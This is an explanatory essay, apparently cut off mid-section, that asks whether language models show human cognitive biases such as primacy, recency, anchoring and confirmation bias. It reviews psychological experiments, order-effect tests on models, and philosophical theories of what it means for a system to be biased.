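# Whether language models have human cognitive biases: recency bias, confirmation bias and the evidence that would decide

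## Cognitive biases in people and the parts of a language model

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard of correct judgement, in a predictable direction. Psychologists developed the concept to describe people. In recent years, researchers have reported many of the same biases, including recency bias and confirmation bias, in large language models, the programs that generate text for chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Critics object that having such biases requires a kind of life that a program does not have.

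In one of the experiments behind these reports, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (*When Evidence Conflicts*, 2026) gave six fairly small language models 920 yes/no health questions, each with two web pages that contradict each other. For a question about vaping, one page states that vape pens may raise the risk of serious disease, and the other that vaping is not harmful at all. Each model answered every question twice, with only the order of the pages changed. Depending on the model, between 11.4 and 25.2 per cent of the answers changed with the order.

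This effect at least partly fits the psychologist's sense of a bias. The experimenters decided which page went first, so its place carries no information about whether vaping is harmful, and an answer that depends on it violates a norm that few people would contest. The departure from that norm also has a direction. All six models gave more correct answers when the correct page came first, 82.5 per cent on average against 71.4 per cent, so the first page evidently had more influence than the second. If the answers had merely been unstable, they would have moved towards the second page about as often as towards the first. The experiment does not show why the first page has more influence, and psychologists have studied the causes of biases from the start.

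### Norm, departure and shortcut

Research on cognitive biases goes back to *Judgment under Uncertainty*, in which Tversky and Kahneman (1974) argued that people estimate probabilities and quantities using a few shortcuts, or heuristics, which are generally useful but lead to predictable errors. They compared this with how people judge distance. Objects that look sharper seem nearer, which is a sensible rule because distant objects usually look less sharp, but it makes people overestimate distances when visibility is poor.

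An argument of this kind needs a norm, a measured departure from it, and a shortcut that would explain the departure. One of their examples has all of these in plain view. Subjects read short personality sketches and judged how likely it was that each described an engineer and not a lawyer. One group of subjects learned that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, the other that the pool held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The norm here is Bayes' rule, which fixes how the odds should depend on the pool:

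P(engineer | sketch) / P(lawyer | sketch) = [P(sketch | engineer) / P(sketch | lawyer)] × [P(engineer) / P(lawyer)]

The first factor on the right, which measures how well the sketch fits each profession, is the same for both groups. The second is 0.7/0.3 for one group and 0.3/0.7 for the other, so the odds should differ between the groups by a factor of (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.44. But the two groups gave essentially the same probabilities.

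Tversky and Kahneman inferred that people judge how likely someone is to be an engineer by how much he resembles their picture of one, a shortcut called representativeness. The make-up of the pool has no effect on resemblance. Two further results support the inference. Without any sketch, subjects used the proportions correctly and answered 0.7 or 0.3. With a sketch that fitted both professions equally well (an able, motivated man whose colleagues like him), they answered 0.5 whatever the pool. Nobody observed the shortcut itself, so it remains a hypothesis, supported by the fact that a person who judged by resemblance would make just this error.

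In another of their demonstrations, which is closer to the swapped web pages, high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending sequence and 512 for the ascending one. The correct answer is 40,320. This is an order effect, a change in the answer caused only by the order in which the material appears. The proposed explanation is that people multiply the first few numbers from left to right, then don't adjust far enough upwards from that partial result. Tversky and Kahneman called the pull of such a starting value anchoring.

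They also wrote that the errors do not come from wishful thinking or from rewards and penalties, and that several persisted even when subjects were paid for correct answers. A cognitive bias in the original sense therefore does not require a motive, and objecting that models cannot be biased only because they lack motives would miss much of what psychologists mean by the term. Beliefs are harder to leave out. The article is about how people form beliefs about uncertain events, and under its standard, a rational judge's probabilities must fit the rest of his beliefs as well as each other. A model's answers could violate Bayes' rule even if the model had no beliefs, but they could conflict with its other beliefs only if it had some.

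Researchers who test language models have mostly adopted the first two parts of the scheme. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) wrote two templates for each of 30 biases, a control and a version with the element that should elicit the bias. In their anchoring test, the model plays, say, a marketing manager who must allocate a budget on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. The second version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87 per cent. With 200 such management scenarios, they built 30,000 tests, ran them on 20 models and found each of the 30 biases in at least some of the models. Many of the models could still lack a given bias, so the result is weak evidence about any particular case. The tests also measure only outputs, while the claim that a model "has" anchoring can mean anything from a pattern in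 its answers to beliefs of its own.

### Primacy and recency

The terms for order effects come from research on memory. Simply Psychology's *Serial Position Effect (Glanzer & Cunitz, 1966)* describes a 1962 experiment on free recall in which the psychologist Bennet Murdock tested 103 students from an introductory course. In free recall, people are given a list of unrelated words one at a time, then write down as many as they can in any order. The serial-position curve plots the share of people who recall a word against the word's place in the list. The curve is U-shaped because people recall the first and last few words well and the middle words poorly. The advantage of the early words is called the primacy effect, and the advantage of the late words is called the recency effect.

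Psychologists have argued ever since about why the curve sags. One possible explanation is rehearsal. *Rehearsal Processes in Free Recall* describes an experiment in which subjects were recorded rehearsing aloud as they studied the list. They rehearsed early words more than the others, and more rehearsal was associated with better recall, which would account for primacy. Recency would arise because people were still repeating the last words just before the test. On this account, both effects depend on what people do while the list is presented. A rival account is that items at the two ends of any dimension, including position in a list, are more distinctive than those in between. This account would apply more easily to a system that receives a sequence but doesn't rehearse it.

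Murdock's curve shows a limit of memory rather than a bias of judgement. A student who forgets the eleventh word of twenty breaks no norm, because no norm requires him to forget evenly. An order effect becomes a cognitive bias when the position of a piece of evidence changes a judgement to which position is irrelevant. The bias is called primacy when the first evidence counts for more and recency when the last does. In these terms, Han and colleagues found primacy, although discussions of bias in language models often concern recency.

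"Recency bias" is also used more loosely to mean that people give too much weight to what happened lately. Tversky and Kahneman described a mechanism for this. People often judge how frequent something is by how easily instances come to mind, a shortcut they called availability, and recent instances come to mind more easily. For example, seeing an overturned car by the roadside raises a driver's estimate of the risk of accidents for a while. In this sense "recent" refers to when something happened, whereas in Murdock's experiment it refers to a place in a list. The difference hardly matters for a person who takes in a list word by word, since the last word is also the latest, but it matters for a text, where the newest document can be at the top of the page.

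### Confirmation bias

Nickerson's (1998) review *Confirmation Bias*, the standard account of the subject, defines confirmation bias as a partiality, in looking for evidence or in making sense of it, towards what someone already believes or expects, or towards a "hypothesis in hand". The review also covers work on memory, so the term includes how people seek, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour a view they already hold.

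People's biased search for evidence shows in the questions they ask. Subjects who had to find out whether a stranger was an extrovert tended to ask questions an extrovert would answer yes to. An introvert would have given much the same answer to some of those questions, but the subjects counted it as evidence of extroversion. Peter Wason's 1960 rule-discovery study is the classic demonstration of the same habit with numbers.

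The exact norm for weighing evidence is that how much an observation D should count for a hypothesis H depends on the likelihood ratio P(D | H) / P(D | not H), the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. An observation with a ratio of 1 provides no evidence either way. People often consider only the numerator. In experiments with bags of coloured beads, subjects became more confident of their hypothesis about a bag after drawing a bead whose colour was equally probable whether the hypothesis was true or false. The norm allows for prior opinions, so someone who starts out nearly certain may rightly remain nearly certain after one contrary observation, but the opinion should not change how much the observation counts as evidence. Nickerson's review includes an experiment by Darley and Gross in which two groups watched the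 same videotape of a child taking a test. Those who believed she came from a well-off family rated her abilities above her school grade, and those who believed she came from a poor family rated them below it.

In studies by Deanna Kuhn, children and young adults remembered evidence as fitting their favoured theory better than it had. Some misremembered the evidence, and others misremembered the theory.

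Two of Nickerson's distinctions matter for the question of machines. The first is between confirmation bias and the work of a lawyer, who argues one side deliberately. Psychologists use the term for "unwitting selectivity", and Nickerson considered the assumption that people can build a case without intending or noticing it fundamental to the concept. The second is between a motivated form, in which people defend beliefs they wish to keep, and an unmotivated form, which appears even when they have no stake in the answer. He thought the evidence for both was good. Like the biases of 1974, then, confirmation bias does not require a motive, but it does require a view that the evidence could favour. Nickerson's wording allows this to be a mere "hypothesis in hand", and a prompt can contain a hypothesis. Much of the dispute is about whether a model holds a hypothesis because it is in the prompt.

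### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Its context is the text available to it when it produces the next token: the instructions, any documents, the conversation so far, and the part of its answer already written. A large network of numerical operations uses the context to calculate a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The program then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities.

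Experimenters can skip the last step and read the probabilities directly. Han and colleagues did so. They took the scores z for YES and NO as the next token and ignored every other token, which gives

P(YES) = exp(z_YES) / (exp(z_YES) + exp(z_NO)).

Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, used the same kind of measurement on Gemma 4, a model from Google. Each prompt contained two short documents that recommended different options, for example Agile and Waterfall (two ways of running a project), followed by a question about which to use. The result is the difference between the natural logarithms of the two words' probabilities, measured in nats. One nat corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1. This method can detect a preference too small to change the answer, and it showed that the first document had the advantage, on average, in all ten versions of the test. However, it measures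 only a single token and no reasoning. Fitch had to discard the pair Queue and Roster because one of the words takes up two tokens.

Training sets the network's parameters, which are the numbers inside it. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, most of it written by people, and the developers adjust the parameters slightly after each batch of predictions. Finetuning trains the model further on instructions and preferred answers, which turns it from a text predictor into a model that responds to requests. Malberg and colleagues thought human biases probably enter models through both stages.

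Most current language models also use causal masking, which lets each position in a text draw only on itself and earlier positions. Suppose a prompt contains the page that warns against vaping, then the page that defends it, then the question. The model can use the first page when it processes the second, but it cannot use the second when it processes the first. It can use both when it processes the question. Swapping the pages reverses the relation between them, so the same evidence in a different order is a different input to the network. This design makes order effects possible but not inevitable, since training can teach a model to give the same answer either way.

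*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) shows that the order of facts in a prompt can clearly affect a model's internal state without causing wrong answers. The prompts stated two facts, such as that Ruby eats the tuna and Simon eats the guava, and asked about one of the two people. The experimenters measured how the model's internal state changed when the question switched from one person to the other. Swapping the two sentences nearly reversed the direction of this change (the cosines were between −0.82 and −0.93 in three models, where −1 means exactly opposite). Apparently the models keep track of such facts by order of mention, yet they correctly answered every question used for this calibration. Sensitivity to order inside a model therefore doesn't prove a bias, which also requires a wrong or unwarranted answer.

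The way a language model processes a prompt bears directly on the dispute about time. In the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, the computer can process all positions in a prompt in parallel. The network works in stages, and the calculation for a position at one stage uses only the previous stage's results for that position and earlier ones. The model therefore need not process the first page before the second. Murdock's students received the early words before the late ones and could use the interval to rehearse. Whatever produces primacy in the answers about vaping does not need such an interval.

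Writing the answer is different because the model produces one token at a time. The program adds each token to the context, and the next token depends on that context. In the usual procedure, the model cannot delete what it has written. If an answer opens with "Yes", the model produces all its later reasons from a context that already contains "Yes". The critics' opponents can therefore point to something that resembles a prior commitment and arises step by step. It played no part in the results of Han and colleagues or of Fitch, because they measured only the first token.

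Many recent models have a thinking mode, in which they write out reasoning before they answer, so that the answer depends on the reasoning. Experimenters can often turn it off. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026), a study of conflicts between what a model learned in training and what its prompt contains, turned it off for the model Qwen3. Malberg and colleagues instead let their models reason freely before choosing an option. An order effect measured on the first token, with no reasoning before it, may shrink, vanish or grow when the same model reasons at length first, so researchers need to test for it in that setting too.

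Finally, by default a model retains nothing between conversations. Use does not change its parameters, and each new conversation starts without any trace of the last. Within a conversation, continuity comes from the earlier turns that the program keeps in the context. Products that offer "memory" store notes or old transcripts and put them back into the context later. The ability to start afresh makes some experiments easier. Tversky and Kahneman also tested anchoring on estimates of the share of African countries in the United Nations, and they needed separate groups of people for the anchors 10 and 65, because a person who has answered once cannot answer afresh. Malberg and colleagues could give the control and biased versions to the same model in two independent calls, and neither answer could affect the other. But the lack of retention makes it harder to test the part of confirmation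 bias that concerns memory. People distort evidence that they met last week. A model can do something comparable only with evidence that is still in its context or that somebody has put back there, so an experimenter must first decide what counts as the model's memory.

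## What it means to say that a system has a bias

All six models in the vaping experiment favoured the first page. People who accept all its figures can still disagree about whether the models "have a primacy bias", because the phrase can describe the answers, a disposition behind the answers, the process that produces them, or a mind that holds beliefs.

### Four readings of the claim

On the behavioural reading, "the model has the bias" means only that the model's outputs show the pattern being tested for. The claim implies that the pattern is not an accident and would recur if someone repeated the test. One wrong answer is very weak evidence of this, since *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) reported "significant variation in the responses given by a single model for the same task". The claim doesn't imply anything about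 the model's results on a different test.

The functional reading attributes to the model a stable disposition that plays the role the bias plays in people, across wordings and tasks. It predicts that a model with a primacy bias will favour the first of two witness statements as well as the first of two web pages, and will continue to do so when somebody rewords the question. Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues wrote in *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs* that language models are subject to bias "functionally resembling cognitive bias". Their claim is not about minds, but it still needs evidence from more than one kind of test.

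On the mechanistic reading, a system has a human bias if the pattern in its behavior comes from the same kind of process as in people. This is partly a claim about people, and psychologists often don't know what the human process is. For example, a model's primacy effect could be of the human kind if distinctiveness explains the effect in people, but not if rehearsal does.

The mentalistic reading is the most demanding. It attributes the pattern to the model's own beliefs, motives or experience. On this reading, saying that a model has confirmation bias implies that the model believes something.

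The behavioural reading can be true when the others are all false. Suppose a model's training text contains many accounts of the experiment with the engineers and lawyers. Given the same personality sketches, the model might reproduce the published answers from memory, but handle the proportions correctly in a new problem about taxis or diseases. Its answers on the original test would neglect the proportions, but it would have no general disposition to neglect them, and it need not have judged anyone by resemblance or believe anything about engineers.

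### A running average

A device much simpler than a language model helps to separate the readings. It stores one number, which starts at 0, and moves it halfway towards each new input:

new value = (old value + input) / 2

After the inputs 0, 0, 1, the value is 0.5. The inputs 1, 0, 0 take the value to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. In general, the value after three inputs is x₁/8 + x₂/4 + x₃/2, so the last input counts four times as much as the first.

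The device's outputs show the pattern of recency bias, and it has a stable disposition to produce that pattern because it applies the same rule to every sequence. The functional reading is also true if the role of recency bias in people is simply to give late evidence more influence. Nobody would defend the mentalistic reading. The mechanistic reading is false if people have recency bias because they recall recent instances more easily, since the device merges each input into one stored number and cannot recall any instance. It would be true if psychologists found that people also keep a single estimate and correct it by a fixed fraction.

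But all of this assumes that giving late inputs more weight is an error. Suppose the inputs are three equally reliable measurements of how much longer a table is than planned. The table doesn't change, so the order of the measurements is irrelevant and the best estimate is their mean, 1/3 mm in both cases. The device ends up 0.17 mm too high with one order and 0.21 mm too low with the other, so by this standard it has a recency bias.

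Now suppose that the inputs are daily readings of the level of a river, which rises or falls by a random amount each night. Older readings are partly out of date, so later ones deserve more weight, by an amount that depends on how fast the river changes. Suppose the error in each reading has variance r, and so does the error in the device's estimate just before the reading. The best new estimate is then halfway between the two, and its error has variance r/2. If the river's overnight change also has variance r/2, the variance of the estimate's error is back at r by the next reading, and halfway is again the right distance to move. For this river, no other way of weighting the readings gives a smaller average squared error. If the overnight change has variance 2r, the best step is about 73 per cent of the way to the new reading, so the device gives the latest reading too little weight.

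The order effect is the same in all three cases, but what the numbers measure determines whether it is a recency bias, no bias or the opposite bias.

### Whether a bias needs a mind

The philosopher Thomas Kelly makes the norm part of the definition of bias. He defended this norm-theoretic account in his 2022 book *Bias: A Philosophical Study*, and in *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot* (2024) he writes that paradigmatic cases of bias "involve systematic departures from genuine norms". The word "genuine" excludes standards that do not apply to the case, such as equal weighting in the case of the river, though it does apply to the table. In *Varieties of Bias* (2024), a survey of the main theories, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson counts it as a strength of the account that it traces people's frequent disagreements about who is biased to disagreements about the norms.

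Kelly's definition of bias doesn't require a mind. He allows that coins, dice and methods of predicting the weather can be biased, according to *Bias*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He distinguishes two senses of the word. The pejorative sense applies to departures from genuine norms, such as a referee's duty to be impartial, and the non-pejorative sense applies to departures from a mere standard of correctness, such as the equal chance of heads and tails. Any bias in the running average is non-pejorative, like a coin's. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing the non-pejorative sense, so it remains in dispute whether people use "biased" in the same sense for a coin and a referee.

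An unbiased process can also produce a biased result. In another review of the book, Public Discourse (2023) gives the example of a philosopher who asks ChatGPT for a randomly generated description of his work and receives one that exaggerates its importance. The description is biased even if ChatGPT did generate it at random.

A steady preference for the first document in Fitch's pairs seems to violate the norm that one should treat like cases alike. As Johnson reports, Kelly denies that this is always a genuine norm. His example is Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two identical bales of hay because it has no reason to choose either. If two documents make equally good cases, a model that must name one does nothing wrong by naming the first. Having more confidence in the first would be harder to justify, and Fitch measured probabilities, which one might well take as a measure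 of confidence. This defense doesn't apply to the vaping pages, because one page was correct and the order affected whether the models agreed with it.

Johnson's own theory, which she has developed since 2020, leaves the norm out. She starts from underdetermination, the fact that limited evidence always fits more than one conclusion. A bias is whatever systematically leads a system to some of these conclusions and away from others. Her main example comes from vision. A shaded disc on a page could be a bump, a hollow or simply flat, and the human visual system settles the matter by assuming that light comes from above. On land this is usually right. A deep-sea creature that lives with light from below would do better with the opposite assumption. Moving halfway to each new input likewise amounts to an assumption about how fast the world changes. In Johnson's sense it is a bias with the river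 as well as with the table, and only the table makes it a bad one. (Her account is therefore broader than the functional reading, which concerns the role of one particular human error.)

It is not obvious whether Johnson's theory of bias requires a mind. She defines social bias, the case she has worked on most, as a mental entity that takes mental states as inputs and gives mental states as outputs. But she also applies the theory to MatGPT, an imaginary admissions program that rejects a woman's application to study mathematics because the successful students in its training data were disproportionately men. Given the same application, an evaluator who openly believes that women are bad at mathematics would reach the same result, as would one who makes that association only unconsciously. If a bias must operate on mental states, MatGPT has one only if it has mental states. Johnson's general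 definition avoids this problem because it covers any "non-evidential assumptions" that systematically narrow the range of hypotheses. She compares these to the inductive biases of machine learning, without which a program could not generalise from its data.

Different processes can produce the same bias, and the remedy may depend on the process. Johnson suggests that reasoning and argument can counteract the belief that men are dangerous by nature, whereas a perceptual association with the same effect calls for exposure to counterexamples. Similarly, two language models with the same order effect might need different fixes if different processes produce it.

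Kelly's *In Defense of Bias*, a reply to Johnson and other critics, objects that many paradigm cases of bias are not best understood as underdetermination. An evaluator who disregards an applicant's excellent grades, for example, does not lack evidence. This matters for confirmation bias because, in some of the worst cases, the evidence was sufficient and somebody explained it away.

The computational linguist Philip Resnik does without a mind from the start. Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, treats anything that can have a bias as a function from inputs to outputs and defines the amount of bias as

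B = 1 / D(P(output | input) ‖ P(output))

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of the outputs given the input differ from their probabilities when the input is ignored. By this measure, a program that always answers YES has infinite bias, and a model becomes less biased the more its answers depend on the prompt. But that holds even if the answers depend on the order of two web pages, which psychologists would call a bias.

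Resnik recognises that his first definition is neutral. To define harmful bias, he compares the function's outputs with those based on the same input without any information that is unacceptable to use. He again takes the inverse of the divergence, which would give the highest score to a function that ignores the forbidden information, so presumably he needs the divergence itself. If the order of the pages is the forbidden information, this comparison is close to what Han and colleagues tested. Somebody still has to decide what to forbid, so the second definition includes the norm that Resnik left out of the first.

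### Answers that look biased and may be reasonable

Norms of reasoning may not apply to language models at all. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, proposed a way round this problem in the later version of his 2023 paper *Cognitive bias in large language models*, now subtitled *A vindicatory approach*. On his "surrogate account", a model has a cognitive bias if the same thing would be a cognitive bias in a person, to whom the norms do apply. Readers who think models only simulate reasoning can apply the account to the outputs alone. Those who think radically different norms apply to models will reject it, but Thorstad replies that they have little reason to look for human biases in models.

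The surrogate account also implies that an answer is not biased in a model if it would be reasonable in a person. Some philosophers and psychologists have argued that many alleged biases in people are reasonable, and Thorstad extends their arguments to three biases that researchers have reported in models.

One is a knowledge effect, in which prior knowledge influences reasoning in a way that classical logic does not allow. In Wason's selection task, people see four cards showing an ace, a king, a two and a seven, and choose which to turn over to test the rule that if a card has an ace on one side, it has a two on the other. Only an ace without a two breaks the rule, so the logical choice is the ace and the seven. Far fewer than 10 per cent of people choose that pair. They tend to choose the ace and the two.

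The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that people are trying to find out whether aces and twos go together at all. Turning over the two is a good way to do this if both are rare. Suppose a tenth of the cards have an ace on the first side, a fifth have a two on the second, and the rule and complete independence are initially equally likely. An ace should then turn up behind a two half the time if the rule holds and a tenth of the time if it doesn't. For a seven, the figures are zero and a tenth, so turning it will usually reveal little. Turning the ace reduces uncertainty by an average of 0.61 bits, compared with 0.15 for the two, 0.05 for the seven and 0.01 for the king.

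Dasgupta and colleagues gave several versions of the task to the language model Chinchilla in 2022. It was never more than about 50 per cent likely to make the logical choice, and in many conditions no more than 20 per cent. It also had a significant tendency to turn the card that corresponds to the two. After five rounds of training that rewarded logical answers, its choices were substantially more logical. Thorstad concludes that there is no more reason to call the model biased than to call people biased, and perhaps less, since the model evidently could learn the logical interpretation. His argument answers the charge of error, but it does not show that Chinchilla reasoned well about probabilities, since a program that simply picked the cards named in the rule would also turn the ace and the two.

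Thorstad's second case is availability bias. Lin and Ng (2023) trained GPT-3 on descriptions of pairs of drugs, each with one of five labels naming the type of interaction. 85.2 per cent of the pairs had the label "negative", meaning no interaction. Lin and Ng then replaced all the medical terms with "N/A" and asked the model to classify what was left. They held that an unbiased model would use each label 20 per cent of the time, and they counted any difference from 20 per cent as availability bias. The difference for "negative" was 26.3 percentage points after 10 training examples, 77.7 after 100, 39.7 after 1,000, 47.0 after 10,000 and 52.0 after all 25,296.

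Thorstad rejects the 20 per cent norm, because a model that has learned that most pairs do not interact should expect the same of a pair about which it knows nothing else. The figure is also arbitrary, since merging the four positive labels into one would raise it to 50. He adds that the model relied on its prior knowledge too little, if anything. With the full training set it answered "negative" 72 per cent of the time, which is below 85.2, but after 100 examples it did so 97.7 per cent of the time, which is above. Even 97.7 would be too low if the task is to name the most probable label, since the right answer is then "negative" every time. Most of Thorstad's criticism still holds, but his claim that the model relied too little on its prior knowledge needs a norm as much as the original accusation did.

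He also distinguishes two things that psychologists have called availability. Subjective availability is the felt ease with which something comes to mind. Objective availability concerns what a person retrieves, or how long retrieval takes. Lin and Ng tested only the objective kind. Because it requires no feeling of ease, a model could have an availability bias in this sense even if the mentalistic reading were false.

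Thorstad discusses anchoring using tests of Codex and CodeGen, two models that write computer code. Jones and Steinhardt (2022) gave the models problems from a standard set of 164, each describing what the code should do. Before each problem they placed a wrong solution that began with up to eight lines of the correct one and then, for example, printed a value it should have returned. With these solutions in place, the models solved fewer problems and often copied the wrong lines.

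Thorstad raises three objections. Nobody had shown that the programs start from the anchor and adjust. The anchors were relevant, since they contained part of the right answer. And both programs had learned mainly from helpful prompts, so they were entitled to presume that the extra code was there for a reason. The last two objections concern the norm, while the first concerns only the mechanistic reading. That reading is in trouble even for people. Thorstad reports that for two decades, studies that traced people's thinking found no adjustment in the early anchoring experiments, such as the one on African countries in the United Nations. It does seem to occur when people supply their own starting point. Asked when George Washington became president, they may start from 1776 and work up to about 1786.5. (He was elected in 1789.)

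Even if a hint is relevant, the models may still be biased, because they can give it too much weight. The problem descriptions contained enough information to show that the hint was wrong. Thorstad accepts that overuse would be a bias but says that Jones and Steinhardt had not demonstrated it. His defence also applies to tests that he does not discuss. In Malberg and colleagues' anchoring test, the model might reasonably have treated the 87 per cent as a hint. Even favouring the first vaping page is somewhat reasonable if the more reliable source usually comes first in the models' training texts. The experimenters knew that the order was meaningless, but the models could take this into account only if the prompt or their training had indicated it.

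It would be easy to excuse every apparent bias in this way. Thorstad quotes Daniel Kahneman's complaint that his critics recognise only "pardonable errors by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists". The 2023 version of the paper partly answered this complaint, because Thorstad did not excuse one of the biases it discussed. *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Thorstad, 2024), a short summary of that version, describes the test for this bias, which Talboy and Fuller based on a famous experiment by Tversky and Kahneman. A disease is likely to kill 600 people, and there are two programmes to choose from. One description gives the number of people each programme would save, and the other gives the number who would die. Saving 200 of the 600 means letting 400 die, so the choice should not depend on the description. People's choices do depend on it, and so did the models' outputs.

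Thorstad holds that there is good evidence for this framing effect and that it is undesirable. The norm is hard to contest, because the two descriptions give the same facts about the outcomes. But the problem is so well known that the usual answers could have been in a model's training text, and the result by itself supports the behavioural reading better than the functional one. *A vindicatory approach* does not include this case study, and lists framing effects, recency bias and confirmation bias among the allegations that still need careful assessment.

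The later version adds an argument about people. Thorstad writes that if two very different kinds of system show the same apparent bias, both may be responding correctly to the same problem, since it would be surprising if they made the same mistake independently. A bias shared by language models and people is weak evidence for this, because the models learn from text that people wrote and could have acquired the mistake from it.

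### Human standards for a different kind of system

Thorstad's defences mostly dispute the norm. Others accept that a model's answers are wrong in the same way as a person's, but deny that the model "really" has the bias, because something other than a human memory produced it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, criticise a closely related assumption, which they call mechanistic chauvinism, that a model lacks genuine competence whenever it solves a problem differently from people. In their example, a model that has learned a general algorithm for addition can add even if people use a different one, whereas a model with a huge table of memorised sums cannot, because the table is no help with a new sum.

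They are writing about competences, and a bias is a defect, but the point also applies to biases. Whether the functional reading is true depends on how generally the pattern occurs, so a non-human process is not evidence against it. Such a process is evidence against the mechanistic reading, and saying so is not chauvinistic. The mistake would be to reject the functional reading because the mechanistic one is false.

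The same article restricts what can count as "a process of the same kind". If the definition included physical facts about brains, a silicon computer would be ruled out by definition and experiments would be pointless. Millière and Rathkopf therefore compare people and models by the steps of the calculation, regardless of the material that carries it out. By this standard, a person who always corrected an estimate by half would share a process with the running average.

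They also warn that a failure does not always prove that a model lacks an ability. One experimental model had to complete a sentence about someone who needed larger jars for his home-made lamps because the ___ were too big. With few internal computation steps it preferred "jars", but with more it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks". If an order effect also disappears with more steps, the model was capable of the right judgement all along, and a claim about its disposition should specify the conditions under which the effect appears. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the primatologist Frans de Waal's term "anthropodenial" to the broader habit of dismissing a capacity because a system does not achieve it in a recognisably human way.

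The opposite error is anthropomorphism, which attributes human qualities to a model without sufficient evidence. The names of the biases can encourage this error. "Anchoring", for example, suggests a starting value and an adjustment, even where nobody has looked for either. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found that the incorrect reasoning in models' responses often differs from human biases and may consist of miscalculations, broken rules of logic or factual mistakes. Researchers can still make this error when they examine a model's internals because, as Millière and Rathkopf point out, they can decode a feature that contributes little to what the network does. Evidence for the mechanistic reading has to show that the human-like process produces the answers.

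The argument that models lack the preconditions for recency bias and confirmation bias is chauvinism of the kind that Millière and Rathkopf describe if it merely defines these biases as requiring a human life. Its proponents can answer that charge by showing that nothing could play the role of either bias without such a life.

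## The argument that models lack what these biases presuppose

To show that nothing could play the role of these biases without a human life, a critic has to say what each bias needs and why a model cannot have it. Put as strongly as possible, the argument runs:

1. Recency bias presupposes a past that fades. Confirmation bias presupposes expectations that somebody holds and wants to keep. Other biases, such as deference to authority or favouritism towards one's own group, presuppose a standing among other people.
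2. Language models have no such past, expectations or standing.
3. So the terms do not apply to language models, whatever their outputs look like.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The argument doesn't mention brains, so it allows that some machines could have these biases. A robot that lived among colleagues and cared about its opinions could have every bias on the list. The argument is also consistent with all the experimental results. An omission that may be a sign of forgetting in a witness is not one in a photograph. Similarly, a critic can accept that six models favoured the first vaping page and still deny that they have a bias of the human kind.

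### Language bias

Torrielli (2024) makes a broader denial in *Stars, Stripes, and Silicon*, calling it a prevalent misconception that models such as ChatGPT exhibit cognitive bias. Torrielli argues that they "do not possess cognitive bias, as they lack cognitive abilities", and that people mistake language bias, which comes from the training text, for cognitive bias. The main examples are cultural. The training text is mostly American English, and women make up less than 15 per cent of the contributors to Wikipedia, so majority views crowd out the others.

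*Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023) set out to demonstrate "pervasive cognitive biases in LLM outputs", the kind of claim that Torrielli rejects. The two papers may not contradict each other, since the behavioural reading is only that the outputs are biased, and Torrielli is writing about cognition.

Torrielli supports the claim that models lack cognitive abilities by citing *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, by Kyle Mahowald and colleagues. That article reports that models have an impressive command of the rules of language but fail many tests of using language to reason about the world. Models could fail many such tests and still have some cognitive ability. Torrielli was also writing about a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. But Torrielli's claim applies to any system that learns statistical patterns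 from text, so better scores alone would not refute it.

The appeal to training text has a different weakness. A skewed sample of opinions explains well why a model gives American answers. It does not explain why an answer about vaping changes when two web pages change places, because both prompts contain the same words. (The way people arrange their texts might explain it, but that is not a surplus of one opinion.)

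Even if training completely explained a model's bias, the bias might still be cognitive. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines arguments that use a system's history to explain away its apparent mind. Such an argument works only if accepting the historical explanation means rejecting the mental one, and often it doesn't. A man whose parents taught him that foreigners steal is still biased himself. The history of a bias is relevant to whether it is cognitive only if that history somehow prevents cognition, which Torrielli asserts but doesn't show.

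### Definition, cause and evidence

The argument from missing preconditions depends largely on what "presuppose" means. Sunburn presupposes the sun by definition, so an identical burn from a lamp isn't sunburn. An injury is the usual cause of a limp, but someone born with one leg shorter than the other can limp too. Tears are the usual evidence of grief, but people can grieve without them.

The critics' argument works only if the precondition is part of what defines the bias, as sun exposure is part of what defines sunburn. If a fading past is only the usual cause of recency bias in people, something else could cause the same bias in a model. If it is only the usual evidence of the bias, researchers have to look for other evidence in models. Millière and Rathkopf make a similar point using the philosopher Ali Boyle's notion of an "investigative kind". On this view, researchers start with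 the human case to learn what to look for, but it doesn't determine what every other case must include.

### Recency in animals and amnesic patients

Serial-position effects occur in animals whose lives are very unlike ours. *Memory processing of serial lists by pigeons, monkeys, and people* (Wright, Santiago and colleagues, 1985) reports experiments in which subjects saw lists of four pictures and had their memory tested after a delay. With the shortest delay, memory improved steadily from the first picture to the last. With intermediate delays the curve was U-shaped, like Murdock's, and with the longest delay the original pattern was reversed, with an advantage for the first picture. The change was fastest in pigeons and slowest in people. If pigeons can show a recency effect, the term can apply to something without a life story or thoughts about the past.

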